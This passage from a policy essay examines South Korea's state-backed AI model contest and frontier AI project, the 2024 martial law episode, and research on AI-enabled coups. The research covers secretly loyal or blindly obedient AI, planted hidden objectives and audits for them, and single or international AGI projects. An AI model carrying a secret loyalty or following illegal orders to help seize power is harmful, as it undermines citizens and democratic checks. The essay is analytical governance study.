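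The ministry is also consulting the three remaining teams about the criteria for the final round. It needs to know what they can realistically be tested on, but the teams will naturally suggest tests they expect to do well on.

### How far behind the frontier

Officials have given inconsistent accounts of the gap between Korean models and the world's best. In August Ryu said the Korean teams had narrowed it since the first round. In October he said it had widened since April, when the American company Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. He also said the competition had helped a Korean model rank third in the Artificial Analysis rankings, although his ministry had put Motif tenth in August. He may have been ranking countries rather than models, in which case South Korea would be third.

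LG has published more specific results. In November it released K-EXAONE 2.5, an improved version of its second-round model, for developers to use free. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that the model scored 74.6 on a test of automating office software, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for GLM 5.3, two Chinese models that anyone can download. LG ran these tests itself and did not compare its model with the best American ones. It says it wants "frontier-level performance" by January 2027.

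The ministry is less optimistic. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, quotes Ryu saying that it would be unrealistic to try to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and that even the new, much larger project should aim for roughly the level of the top Chinese models. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, compared the two projects by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Models in the competition have 300 billion to 1 trillion, and he expects a frontier model to need 2 trillion to about 10 trillion. A model with more parameters needs more chips, though it isn't necessarily better.

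The Korean models seem close to good Chinese open models at some practical tasks and clearly behind the American frontier, though the gap is hard to express as a single number. For now, a president who secretly took over one of the Korean teams would gain little beyond what he could already download from a Chinese company.

### From a contest to a shareholding

Bae announced the change of course in July. He said a frontier model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, costing around ₩3.5 trillion, while the competing teams were each getting 500 to 735 older Nvidia chips. Bae was considering buying shares or setting up a special purpose company, according to 김's *배경훈 부총리 "현행 독자 모델 지원으론 최상위 AI 개발 한계*. He wanted the government to share responsibility for the result and help produce it, not just pay for chips.

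In late September, reports that the ministry might scrap the contest caused some confusion among the companies. Ryu said at a briefing on 2 October that the contest would continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries, and that the frontier project would be separate. He conceded that elimination had "created a stigma" for the losers. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the three remaining teams told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources.

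Pooling the chips may well make engineering sense, since ten thousand in one place can train a larger model than two thousand in each of five places. But the government would lose much of its power to discipline the developer. With five teams, it could drop Naver and still have four, whereas dropping the developer of a single project would mean giving up on a Korean frontier model. Bae has already told the National Assembly that failure would do serious harm to the economy, and Japan's minister said much the same about Rapidus. Pooling would also make control of the project more valuable, because whoever directed it would direct most of the country's capacity to build a frontier model.

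Critics doubt that the two projects can stay separate. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to first say what the project should achieve and how long it should take. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the government designed the contest and that "What was lacking was our strategy", according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

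### Whose idea was it?

At a National Assembly hearing on 6 October, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party asked who had decided to spend so much, and where. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*, reports that Bae said he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the Blue House and the budget authorities. He added that officials had not written up the minutes of some meetings.

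At a second hearing, on the 23rd, Bae said the project was not a presidential order. He had formally reported it to President Lee Jae Myung at a fiscal strategy meeting, which Park said took place in July. Park asked how a draft budget could then have existed on 29 May. Bae said that Mythos had prompted the discussion in the spring, budget requests were due in May, and his ministry had prepared the project in about a month, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*.

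Park had asked for the draft budget three times. Bae refused because the budget authorities objected that there was no precedent, but he offered to let lawmakers come and read it. That is better than nothing, but the missing minutes still matter, because prosecutors could trace President Park Geun-hye's order to the pension fund only through memos and notes her officials had kept. If the Blue House pressured the AI project, investigators might have much less evidence.

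Bae had first planned to give the contest's two winners the frontier work as a grant. He told the Assembly that raising their support from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry decided to open a new tender and buy shares instead. Park was not satisfied and called the project an "AI Daejang-dong", according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "독파모와 프론티어 AI, 별개 사업 아냐"…'AI 대장동' 정면 반박*. Daejang-dong was a property development in the city of Seongnam in which a public corporation held just over half the shares but a few private investors took most of the dividends. Lee was the city's mayor at the time and denies wrongdoing. Park offered no evidence that anything similar was happening with AI, but his comparison shows that a public majority does not by itself protect the public's money, and that the share terms matter at least as much.

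The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The money for the frontier project was to come from a new Future Response Fund, and 박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, reports that the parties cut the fund's planned spending from ₩45.4 trillion to ₩39 trillion. It is unclear whether they also cut the frontier project. The September proposal had ₩3.85 trillion for chips, ₩800 billion for data and ₩25 billion for talent, a total of ₩4.675 trillion, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) lists ₩4.6 trillion for the same three items, but this may be the September total cut off after one decimal place instead of rounded to ₩4.7 trillion. After the vote, the ministry published only about two pages on its whole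 budget, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*, which leaves the question open.

In October, the ministry planned to open the tender after the vote, choose a lead developer as early as February 2027 and start work in March. The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says that single companies, consortiums and special purpose vehicles may all bid. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment. Ryu also said the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investors. That could be a large omission, because a foreign shareholder can ask its own government for help if it objects to the South Korean government's demands, as Coupang has done.

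### What ₩4.7 trillion could buy

The government says it wants shares so that the public can share any profits. Shares usually bring votes too. Assume that the project becomes one company, that every won buys the same number of shares, and that every share has one vote. If private investors put in *P* trillion won, the state's share is:

4.7 / (4.7 + *P*)

Private investors have to match the government's money. If they match it exactly, the state gets a 50 percent share. The state's share would fall below 30 percent only if private investors put in more than about ₩11 trillion.

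| Private investment (₩ trillion) | State's share | What the state could do if every shareholder voted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.7 | 50.0% | Block any decision, but pass none alone |
| 8 | 37.0% | Block a merger or a change to the company's articles |
| 11 | 29.9% | Block neither without allies |

The third row uses the ₩11 trillion of private investment that Park mentioned. He also spoke of a company with capital of ₩16 trillion. The ministry has not confirmed either figure.

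South Korean law lets the government designate a company as a public institution if the state holds at least half of the shares, or at least 30 percent together with effective control, for example through appointing executives. If the state and private partners invested equally, the company would qualify on shares alone. Public institutions must follow government rules on budgets, hiring and pay. AI companies that compete with American firms for researchers would strongly object to these rules, so private partners have good reason to keep the state's share below 30 percent.

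If the state and private investors each put ₩4.7 trillion into the company, the state could have anywhere from one-third to two-thirds of the votes, depending on who holds the non-voting shares. South Korean company law normally allows no more than a quarter of a company's shares to be non-voting, which here would be ₩2.35 trillion of ₩9.4 trillion. If the state took all of these, it would have ₩2.35 trillion of the ₩7.05 trillion in voting shares, or one-third. If private investors took them all, the state would have ₩4.7 trillion of the ₩7.05 trillion, or two-thirds, enough to change the company's articles by itself. Japan's government took most of its Rapidus shares without votes, which it can activate in a crisis, and has only 11.5 percent of the votes. For the South Korean state to have the same share, about 43 percent of the company's shares would have to be non-voting, which would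 probably require a special law.

Shares may not be proportional to the cash each partner invests, because LG or SK Telecom might also contribute a finished model, data or a team of engineers in return for shares. If the partners valued these contributions at ₩3 trillion, and the state and the companies put in equal cash, the state's share would drop from 50 to 38 percent. Officials would have to decide what an AI model is worth, and a generous valuation would be an easy way to favour a company. When Chun's government gave away Kukje's businesses, much of the favour to the buyers came from the price set for the shares.

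The state also may not get its money back. About four-fifths of the ₩4.7 trillion would go on chips that may be outdated within a few years. If the model fails, the public will own part of a company whose main asset is those chips.

According to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, Park also worried that companies might feel obliged to invest. When the Constitutional Court removed President Park Geun-hye from office, it reasoned that a company could hardly refuse a president's request for donations. Investors in the AI project would at least get shares in return, and some companies will be eager to join. But if the tender were ₩2 trillion short in February, a phone call from the Blue House to the head of a chaebol would solve the problem. The head would have to weigh a doubtful investment against the goodwill of the government that taxes and regulates the group.

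Ryu says that South Korea needs the model as a national security and strategic asset. A government that sees a model this way is less likely to be content with holding shares and collecting dividends. It will probably want a say in who may use the model and whether to release it openly, and it can write those rights into the investment contract regardless of its voting share.

### The computing centre that companies would not bid for

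Companies have already refused the government's terms once, for a national AI computing centre. In February 2025 the science ministry invited them to build it through a special purpose company. The public side would hold 51 percent of the company and the private side 49, even though private companies were supposed to run the centre. The centre also had to be outside the Seoul area, and half of its AI chips had to be Korean by 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *[현장] "美 스타게이트·中 딥시크 추격한다"…韓, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅 센터 2027년 개소*. Two tenders failed, and the government gave up its majority.

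A group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's computer services company, was the only bidder for the revised project. It signed the project and shareholder agreements by 11 May 2026. Seoul Shinmun's *삼성SDS, 2.5조 규모 ‘국가 AI컴퓨팅센터’ 최종 사업자 확정* (2026) puts the public investment at ₩116 billion and the private investment at ₩284 billion, which gives the public side 29 percent. This share was probably set just below 30 percent on purpose, given the law on public institutions. However, the "private" group includes South Jeolla Province, so public bodies may hold slightly more than 29 percent.

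The companies got the state to give up its majority stake, and nobody seems to have punished them for holding out. In 1998, LG depended on state-controlled credit and gave up its chip business under pressure. Samsung didn't need the government's credit in 2025, but the government needed a company that could build and run a large data centre. With only one bidder, the government had little bargaining power. If Samsung SDS had asked for better terms in the final negotiations, the ministry would have had to agree or let the bidding fail a third time.

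The state may regain some influence through loans. The centre, planned to have 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028, will cost ₩2.5 trillion. Shareholders have put in only ₩400 billion, so the company has to raise the other ₩2.1 trillion. The first terms included cheap loans through the Korea Development Bank. If state lenders end up providing most of the money, the loan conditions could give the state more influence than its 29 percent stake, particularly if the centre has too few customers when it opens.

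Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT, which are independent of Samsung, all joined the Samsung SDS consortium that signed in May. Naver had refused to re-enter the model contest less than four months earlier, and Kakao and KT had also stayed out. In August the government picked Kakao, KT and SK Telecom to run the free national chatbot service, with ₩250 billion set aside for 2027. On the fifth test, then, large Korean technology companies can turn down one government project and still be chosen for another. This is reassuring, but declining to enter a contest is a milder refusal than turning down a president who asks for a version of the company's model, which none of them has publicly done.

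### The state as investor in Upstage

Smaller companies depend more on public money. Much of it comes through the Public Growth Fund, a ₩150 trillion pool of state and private finance that Lee's government launched in late 2025 to invest in AI, batteries, biotechnology and other industries over five years. The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports that the fund had provided more than ₩8 trillion to AI-related companies by the end of November and plans more than ₩10 trillion for 2027.

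On 30 April 2026 the fund's committee approved public investments in the computing centre and Upstage. Upstage was raising about ₩560 billion, of which ₩100 billion, or about 18 percent, would come from the state-run part of the fund, according to Asia Today's *정부, AI 경쟁력에 8.4조 투입…에너지·소재까지 확대*. The state's share of the whole company must be below 18 percent, because existing shareholders also own part of it.

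Upstage was one of the four teams in the model contest at the time. Less than four months later, the science ministry judged it against Motif, and Upstage advanced. There is no sign that the investment affected the score. The financial regulator oversees the fund, while the science ministry runs the contest, and Upstage may have had the better case for practical use. But the state now has a financial interest in one of the companies it is judging. If Upstage reaches the final two in February, its shares will probably gain value, and the public will own some of that gain. The ministry could defend its decision much more easily if it had published Motif's and Upstage's scores.

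Upstage, a start-up, also trains its national model on government-owned chips. In that respect it resembles the hypothetical Seorak AI, whose borrowed computers mattered more than the state's small shareholding. LG and SK Telecom use the government's chips too, but both companies belong to groups that could afford to buy their own. A minister who wanted an unusual favour from one of the three would therefore have the best chance with Upstage.

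The budget minister, Park Hong-keun, said the state should act as an early investor and customer for new industries, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은*. This combination is very attractive to a young AI company, but it also means that one government can own part of the company, lend it chips, grade its model and buy its product. Each of these is fairly normal by itself, but together they leave the company few ways to earn money without the state's approval.

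### Officials from LG and Naver

In 2025 President Lee filled two important AI posts with people from the competing companies. Bae ran LG AI Research before he became science minister. Ha Jung-woo, Lee's first senior secretary for AI, came from Naver Cloud. These appointments gave the government very close ties to firms, which Evans's embedded autonomy requires. A former head of an AI laboratory is less likely to believe a company that exaggerates how many chips it needs.

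Officials like these also have to be independent of their old employers. The results of the contest don't suggest simple favouritism, since the ministry eliminated Naver while Ha was advising the president, and LG, which it kept, had a strong model. Still, Bae's ministry is judging the laboratory he used to run, and if LG wins a place in the frontier project, its rivals will point this out.

Under South Korea's conflict-of-interest law, in force since May 2022, officials must report when their work affects an organisation they worked for in the two years before taking office, and ask to step aside. Senior officials must also declare what they did in the private sector over the previous three years. A separate ethics law requires them to sell shares related to their duties, or put them in a blind trust, if the shares are worth more than ₩30 million. For three years after leaving office, they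 generally need approval to join a company connected to their former work.

These rules work best for a single decision, such as LG's score in the second round. Bae can leave that to a panel, and Ryu announced the August results. The rules are much weaker for general policy. For example, Bae proposed the frontier project, and LG could become one of its main beneficiaries. Because LG is among the country's leading AI developers, he would have to give up most of his job to avoid every AI decision that affects it. The law also allows an official to continue under supervision if nobody can easily replace him, and a science minister could argue that this applies to him.

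It would therefore help more if the ministry let an outside panel choose the lead developer in February and published the scores and a list of any decisions from which Bae had recused himself. Naver, SK Telecom and Motif could then check whether the minister's old laboratory had received special treatment, and challenge the result if they thought it had.

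## What would change if such a partnership held AGI

The safeguards around Korea's frontier project depend on the president staying roughly within the law. President Yoon Suk Yeol did not do so on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent soldiers into the National Assembly. He gave up about six hours later, partly because soldiers and officials refused orders or carried them out slowly. AI systems could one day do much of their work, and a ruler might get such systems from a partly state-owned company.

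### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon's opponents controlled the Assembly, where they were blocking his budget and impeaching officials. He had been talking about emergency measures for about a year. In March 2024 his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, objected to the idea over dinner. That September Yoon moved Shin to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, whom he had known since high school. The main events of the night were:

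- 22:17: Yoon told his cabinet in a meeting that lasted five minutes. Most ministers objected.
- 22:27: He declared martial law on television. A minute later Kim told the head of military counterintelligence to arrest a list of politicians.
- 22:48: Troops asked to fly helicopters through restricted airspace to the Assembly. The Capital Defense Command refused several times because it did not know what the flights were for. It agreed at 23:31.
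- 23:04: Police closed the Assembly's gates. Some lawmakers climbed the fence.
- 23:25: The army chief, Park An-su, issued the martial law decree.
- 23:50: The first helicopters approached.
- 00:36: Soldiers broke windows and entered the building.
- 00:48: The Assembly opened an emergency session. At about the same time, Yoon and Kim ordered two commanders to break into the chamber and drag the lawmakers out.
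- 01:02: All 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. The soldiers started leaving nine minutes later.
- 04:26: Yoon announced that he would lift martial law.

The decree banned rallies, strikes and all political activity, including the Assembly's. It put all media and publications under military control, prohibited "fake news", and allowed arrests without a warrant. Korea's constitution lets a president restrict the press and public meetings under martial law, but not suspend the Assembly.

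Several officials later said they had resisted. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to help arrest opponents. Hong refused, and Yoon fired him. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, said he had ignored a request to track politicians' locations because tracking them without a warrant was illegal. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, said he had kept live ammunition from individual soldiers and told them not to enter the chamber. Some troops sent to seize election commission offices stopped at rest areas on the way, and others passed the time eating noodles at a convenience store.

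Most of these men had good reason to emphasise their reluctance, because investigators were questioning everyone involved. Many people also obeyed. The army deployed about 1,580 troops, and Cho's own police closed the gates. The prime minister signed a backdated version of the proclamation, then asked for it to be destroyed.

Assembly staff blocked doors with furniture and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers, while citizens helped lawmakers get past the police. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, called people to the Assembly in a YouTube livestream that 70,000 were watching.

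Technology companies barely had to choose a side. Naver's portal had problems, but Naver and Kakao blamed heavy traffic, and the science ministry said it had received no requests related to martial law. Yoon did order his interior minister to cut off power and water to a polling company and four news organisations critical of him. The minister called the fire service, which never cut anything off. The night therefore gives no evidence about whether a phone company would have refused to locate a lawmaker, or whether a portal would have refused to remove a video.

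### The trials so far

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and Lee won the election that followed. In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and Kim to 30 years. Yoon argues that he only meant to warn the opposition and that declaring martial law is not in itself an insurrection. The Seoul High Court will rule on his appeal on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). The special counsel has again asked for the death penalty.

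One of Yoon's convictions is final. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that the court confirmed a seven-year term in July. He was convicted of failing to let cabinet members deliberate, falsifying and destroying the proclamation, and using presidential guards to resist arrest. He is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drone flights to North Korea, which prosecutors say he ordered to create a pretext for martial law.

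On the second anniversary of the martial law declaration, President Lee promised new safeguards against another insurrection, including a constitutional amendment, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026). The leaders of Yoon's party skipped the ceremony. The Korea Times' *Rival parties trade barbs on 2nd anniv. of martial law declaration* (2026) quotes the party's chairman, Jang Dong-hyeok, accusing the government of exploiting the affair, though some of his lawmakers apologised. The two parties agree less now than they did in the chamber on the night of the declaration, which will make an amendment harder to pass.

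### Which refusals would remain?

The refusal to clear the helicopters was a minor bureaucratic obstacle, but it delayed the troops by 43 minutes. Without the delay, if everything else had taken as long as it did, soldiers would have entered the building at 23:53, almost an hour before the session opened, instead of 12 minutes before. Ending martial law takes a majority of all 300 members, or 151 votes, so keeping out 40 of the 190 lawmakers who voted would have been enough to save the decree.

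An AI system managing the airspace could also have refused, if its rules required a stated purpose and no minister could override them. If it had put the minister's orders first, it would have cleared the flights immediately.

The clearest loss would be refusals like Kwak's. A robot that follows its commander's orders would break down a door when told to, and it would not delay by stopping for noodles on the way, as some soldiers did. Citizens would also lose some of their influence, because a crowd could still block robots but could not shame them. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, he walked away.

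Hong and Cho refused to help find people. An AI system could do that work by searching phone and camera records, so whoever holds the records would have to refuse access to stop it. In Korea, the holders include SK Telecom and KT, which also take part in the government's AI projects.

Lawmakers could still vote to end martial law, because the constitution gives that vote to people. But the 2024 vote ended the siege of the National Assembly only because the soldiers left afterwards. Military AI would need to be instructed in advance that the Assembly's vote outranks the president's order. Ministers' objections would matter as little as they did in 2024, when Yoon ignored them.

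Human refusals also have the advantage of coming from different people. Suppose a plan needs five officers, each with a 30 percent chance of refusing, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 percent

If five copies of the same AI model did those jobs, they would probably all make the same decision, and the chance of a refusal would stay near 30 percent. Real officers influence one another, so the chance that one of them refuses is below 83 percent, but the difference is still large.

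By the same calculation, a model that refused illegal orders 95 percent of the time would be a better safeguard than the five officers. Plenty of people obeyed Yoon, and a well-trained model would have had no pension to lose by refusing. The danger depends on whose instructions the model puts first. The company that trains the model, or whoever can give that company orders, decides this.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

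Davidson and colleagues fear that AI will remove this human check. They assume AI will surpass the best human experts in areas like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and will control robots that can replace soldiers. Openly obedient AI and secretly loyal AI are mainly dangerous once armies and governments use such systems widely, but exclusive access to them could be dangerous earlier.

They do not assume that only one company has such AI, that the country is already authoritarian, or that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A ruler can have the AI aligned to himself if that problem is solved, but even if it isn't, he might attempt a coup with AI that only appears to obey him.

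A government would not need to automate its whole army. About 150 soldiers overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because other forces did not intervene. Yoon sent ten times as many troops as Gabon's plotters had, but too few of them were willing to use force. Obedient robots would have made up for that shortage.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much work such AI could do. By 2030, they say, the largest AI company might have chips that perform 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies:

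10^23 / 10^17 = 10^6 and 10^23 / 10^13 = 10^10

Korea's frontier project would be far smaller. If each of its 10,000 Vera Rubin chips did the work of ten of the older Nvidia chips used in that estimate, the project would have about a thousandth of the computing power, enough for between 1,000 and 10 million copies. A thousand copies would be too few to staff a ministry, while 10 million is several times the number of public officials in South Korea. That range is too wide to show whether the project would be dangerous.

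Even without a coup, cheap AI labour would let governments enforce the law selectively against opponents, using the many legal powers that they now rarely use because they lack staff. Korean governments have already done this to companies with human tax inspectors and prosecutors, including to Hyundai when its founder ran for president. With AI, they could examine the accounts of every opposition donor.

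They also worry that a government with large revenues from AI would depend less on taxpayers, much as some oil states do. Korea wants shares in its frontier project partly so that the public can benefit from the profits. That is a reasonable aim, but if the dividends became large enough to replace taxes, voters would lose some of their influence over the government.

### Remedies and objections

The proposed remedies begin with rules. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty, and would publish a description of how it should behave. No single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup, and an army would buy from several suppliers. Independent auditors would check both the model and its training data for hidden loyalties. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, auditors who could see the training data found an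 objective that researchers had planted, while auditors with only outside access did not. Developers would also log how people used their systems and tell lawmakers from all major parties what the systems could do.

A ruler planning a coup could cancel many of these measures. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but expect that most people in power would attempt a coup only if it were easy, so anything that made one harder would still help. That is plausible for a minister who happens to get the chance, but less reassuring about Yoon, who replaced a minister who objected and kept planning.

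Armies might also decline to buy robots that could overthrow their government. They will be careful in peacetime, but South Korea has more reason than most democracies to automate quickly, because it faces a hostile neighbour and has a shrinking supply of young conscripts.

It is also uncertain whether anyone will have AI much better than everyone else's. More than 20 groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, up from four in the two decades before. Davidson and colleagues think rising costs will reverse this trend. If they are wrong, their argument about exclusive access is much weaker. The argument about obedient soldiers would be unaffected, because it requires only one army with a badly designed chain of command.

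### The three routes in a part state-owned company

If a ruler wanted AI that openly obeyed him, his government would probably order it as a customer. A defence ministry might ask the developer for a version that puts the president's instructions first, arguing that soldiers already obey him. A private company can refuse and lose the contract. If Korea's frontier developer refused, it might also lose its chips and loans, and it would have to explain its refusal to directors the government had helped to choose.

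State part-ownership also weakens one of the more practical remedies, contracts between AI companies and governments. Davidson and colleagues place a lot of hope in these contracts because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself, and they prefer public-private partnerships to nationalisation for a similar reason. But a state with a large share of the votes in its supplier can influence both sides of the contract. The terms will restrain the state more if changing them requires the consent of the private directors or the legislature.

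Where state ownership gives officials board seats and access to the training records, they are better placed to catch a chief executive who is secretly building a system loyal to himself. They are also better placed to plant a secret loyalty of their own, which makes the state a poor choice of auditor. Korea would need an auditor from outside both the company and the ministry, perhaps one who answers to the National Assembly. A country that builds on a foreign model could also unknowingly import a secret loyalty. The early versions of Taiwan's TAIDE, which researchers built on an American model, were exposed to this risk in theory, though they were far too weak for it to matter.

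Exclusive access depends on what happens before a model's release. Developers often use a model internally for months first, and ministers could ask to use it too. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three ordinary years of AI progress within four months of AI taking over all AI research. If anything like that happened, quarterly briefings like those Japan's government is supposed to give experts on Rapidus would come too late. Korea's original contest at least required open release, but the government has not said whether the frontier project will.

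### One project or several?

Pooling a country's chips in one project could make its AI safer, but could also make its government more dangerous. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether Western countries should develop AGI together in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. They think the answer is very unclear, but guess that a single project would do more harm than good.

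A single project would end the race between Western developers, a race that tempts them to neglect safety. It might not slow the race with China, which could respond by merging its own projects. The single project would have more money to protect its models from theft, but would also be a more attractive target. China might try to slow the project down by blockading Taiwan.

Their main worry is concentrated power. Competitors have the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and a single project would have no competitors. It would also have less reason to sell its best models widely. Governments work closely with any important AI developer, but a president with limited time can supervise one project much more closely than five. A government could require a single project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but it could later drop that requirement, whereas real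 competitors don't need its permission.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively takes the other side. It argues that a group of democracies with a monopoly on AGI could slow down at the most dangerous moment, and that no member would trust the others without checks and balances. It proposes nine founding members, including Japan and South Korea because the project would need their chip industries. Taiwan would not be a founder, though it could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

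The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing what it may be loyal to, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Japan and South Korea could block a major decision if two other founders joined them. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and could shut down the project's data centres.

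These rights would be far stronger than anything Tokyo or Seoul has over an American AI company now. But they would protect countries from each other better than they would protect citizens from their own governments. The author doubts that Washington would accept the shutdown switches, lists bureaucracy and concentrated power among his main concerns, and has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote about it.

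Korea's frontier project involves much less centralisation, because Koreans could still buy foreign models. Hadshar and Davidson's point about competition therefore applies only weakly. Their point about closeness to the government applies more strongly than in the United States, because the Korean state would provide the chips, own shares and judge the results.

### Do the AI laws bind the government?

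All three countries now have a general AI law, and these laws do little to restrain soldiers or spies.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to manage the risks of the most powerful models and of AI used in areas such as hiring and health care. It also covers some government uses of AI, such as helping to decide who gets a public service. But it exempts AI used only for national defence or national security, and a presidential decree defines what falls under that exemption, so the government helps to decide how far the law restrains it. The science ministry enforces the Act, with fines of up to only ₩30 million (about $22,000). If the ministry's frontier project goes ahead, the ministry will be supervising a company in which the state has a large stake.

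Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no fines. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, directs government bodies to use AI, and calls on companies to cooperate. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give companies guidance. This is administrative guidance again, with its old weakness that nobody can be sure what will happen to a company that declines. The Act contains no special limits on the Self-Defense Forces.

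Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. The act mostly lists principles, such as privacy, transparency and human control, and instructs ministries to write more detailed rules. It comes closest to addressing the state directly, because agencies that use AI are supposed to assess the risks and set internal rules. It does not appear to exempt the military, but it has no penalties, so a court would have little to enforce.

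Older laws do bind all three governments, and Korean judges convicted Yoon of insurrection without an AI law. But those laws mostly work only after a ruler has failed and someone is free to prosecute him. An AI law could apply earlier, for example by forbidding developers to supply the government with models that follow illegal orders, but none of the three countries has one that does this.

### Four companies and the five tests

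The table applies the five separation tests to the main companies and projects in the three countries. "Unknown" means that no terms are public or that the government has not yet decided them.

| | TSMC | Rapidus | Noetra | Korea's frontier project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who votes the shares? | Mostly foreign investors; Taiwan's government has 6.38% | Private companies; Japan's government has 11.5%, or 58.8% after conversion | Apparently the founders; no state shares reported | Unknown; the state plans to buy about ₩4.7 trillion of shares |
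| Who picks the managers? | The board, on which the government has one of ten seats | The board; the state can veto directors | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who can cut off money or inputs? | Taiwan's government, through land and power; Washington, through equipment and software | The industry ministry | The ministry, through later payments; the founders, through engineers and data | The science ministry and state lenders; Washington, through chips |
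| Who can order or punish? | Taiwan's economy ministry, on foreign plants; Washington, on exports | The industry minister, who must approve changes of plan | Unknown contract; the ministry can also issue guidance | Unknown contract; regulators, tax officials and prosecutors |
| Can it refuse and survive? | Customers, yes; Taipei, probably; an American export rule, no | Small requests, perhaps | Doubtful, though its founders could | Unknown; a chaebol could more easily than a start-up |

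The unknown terms are all in the last two columns. The terms for TSMC and Rapidus are fairly well known, but these companies make chips and would never hold their customers' models. Noetra and the Korean project would hold the models, and outsiders don't know who will choose their managers or what the state may demand under the contract. The Korean government can still fix this before it signs anything in February, but Japan has already awarded Noetra its first ¥387.3 billion.

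### Too far behind to matter?

Korea and Japan are unlikely to build the first AGI because their developers trail the American ones and rely on Nvidia's chips. What their presidents and prime ministers could do with AGI may therefore be a less pressing concern.

A follower may not stay behind for long enough to make the question go away. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, according to the figures that Davidson and colleagues use. Suppose an American company trains the first AGI on 90,000 of the newest chips. If that trend held, a Korean team could match it two years later with 10,000 chips, the number its government plans to buy:

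90,000 / 3^2 = 10,000

The trend may not continue, and the Korean team would also need to know how the Americans had done it. Still, if these assumptions hold, being behind gives Korea a couple of years to prepare but does not protect it permanently.

A ruler who only wants to control his own country also doesn't need the world's best AI. A two-year-old model might be good enough to run robotic soldiers that obey him. Being behind would hurt him much more in persuasion and strategy, because Korean journalists and opposition lawmakers could use American models that were better than the president's. He would have to block those services first. Yoon's martial law decree, which placed all media under military control, would have given him an excuse to do so.

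### Washington as a safeguard

American suppliers could withdraw their support from a ruler who seized power, but how quickly that worked would depend on what he had bought from them. An American company could shut off a model running on its servers within minutes, but someone in California would have to decide to do so while it was still unclear what was happening in Seoul. A chip embargo would take months to have an effect, and Yoon's attempt to impose martial law was over in six hours.

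Washington might also choose not to act, since these countries' dependence on it gives it the means to stop a leader who seizes power but no duty to do so. During the Cold War it kept its alliance with South Korea while Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan ruled as dictators, and it paid for much of Taiwan's development under martial law. American officials might well tolerate a Korean or Japanese leader who seized power but supported them against China.

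It also gives the American president leverage over democratic governments that have done nothing wrong. He could threaten to withhold chips or models in a dispute about tariffs, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has already complied quickly with an American export rule. If an ally's ministries and army all used one American model, that country's government would also be exposed to any hidden loyalty in the model. A domestic model reduces this danger, which is the best argument for what Seoul and Tokyo are spending to build their own.

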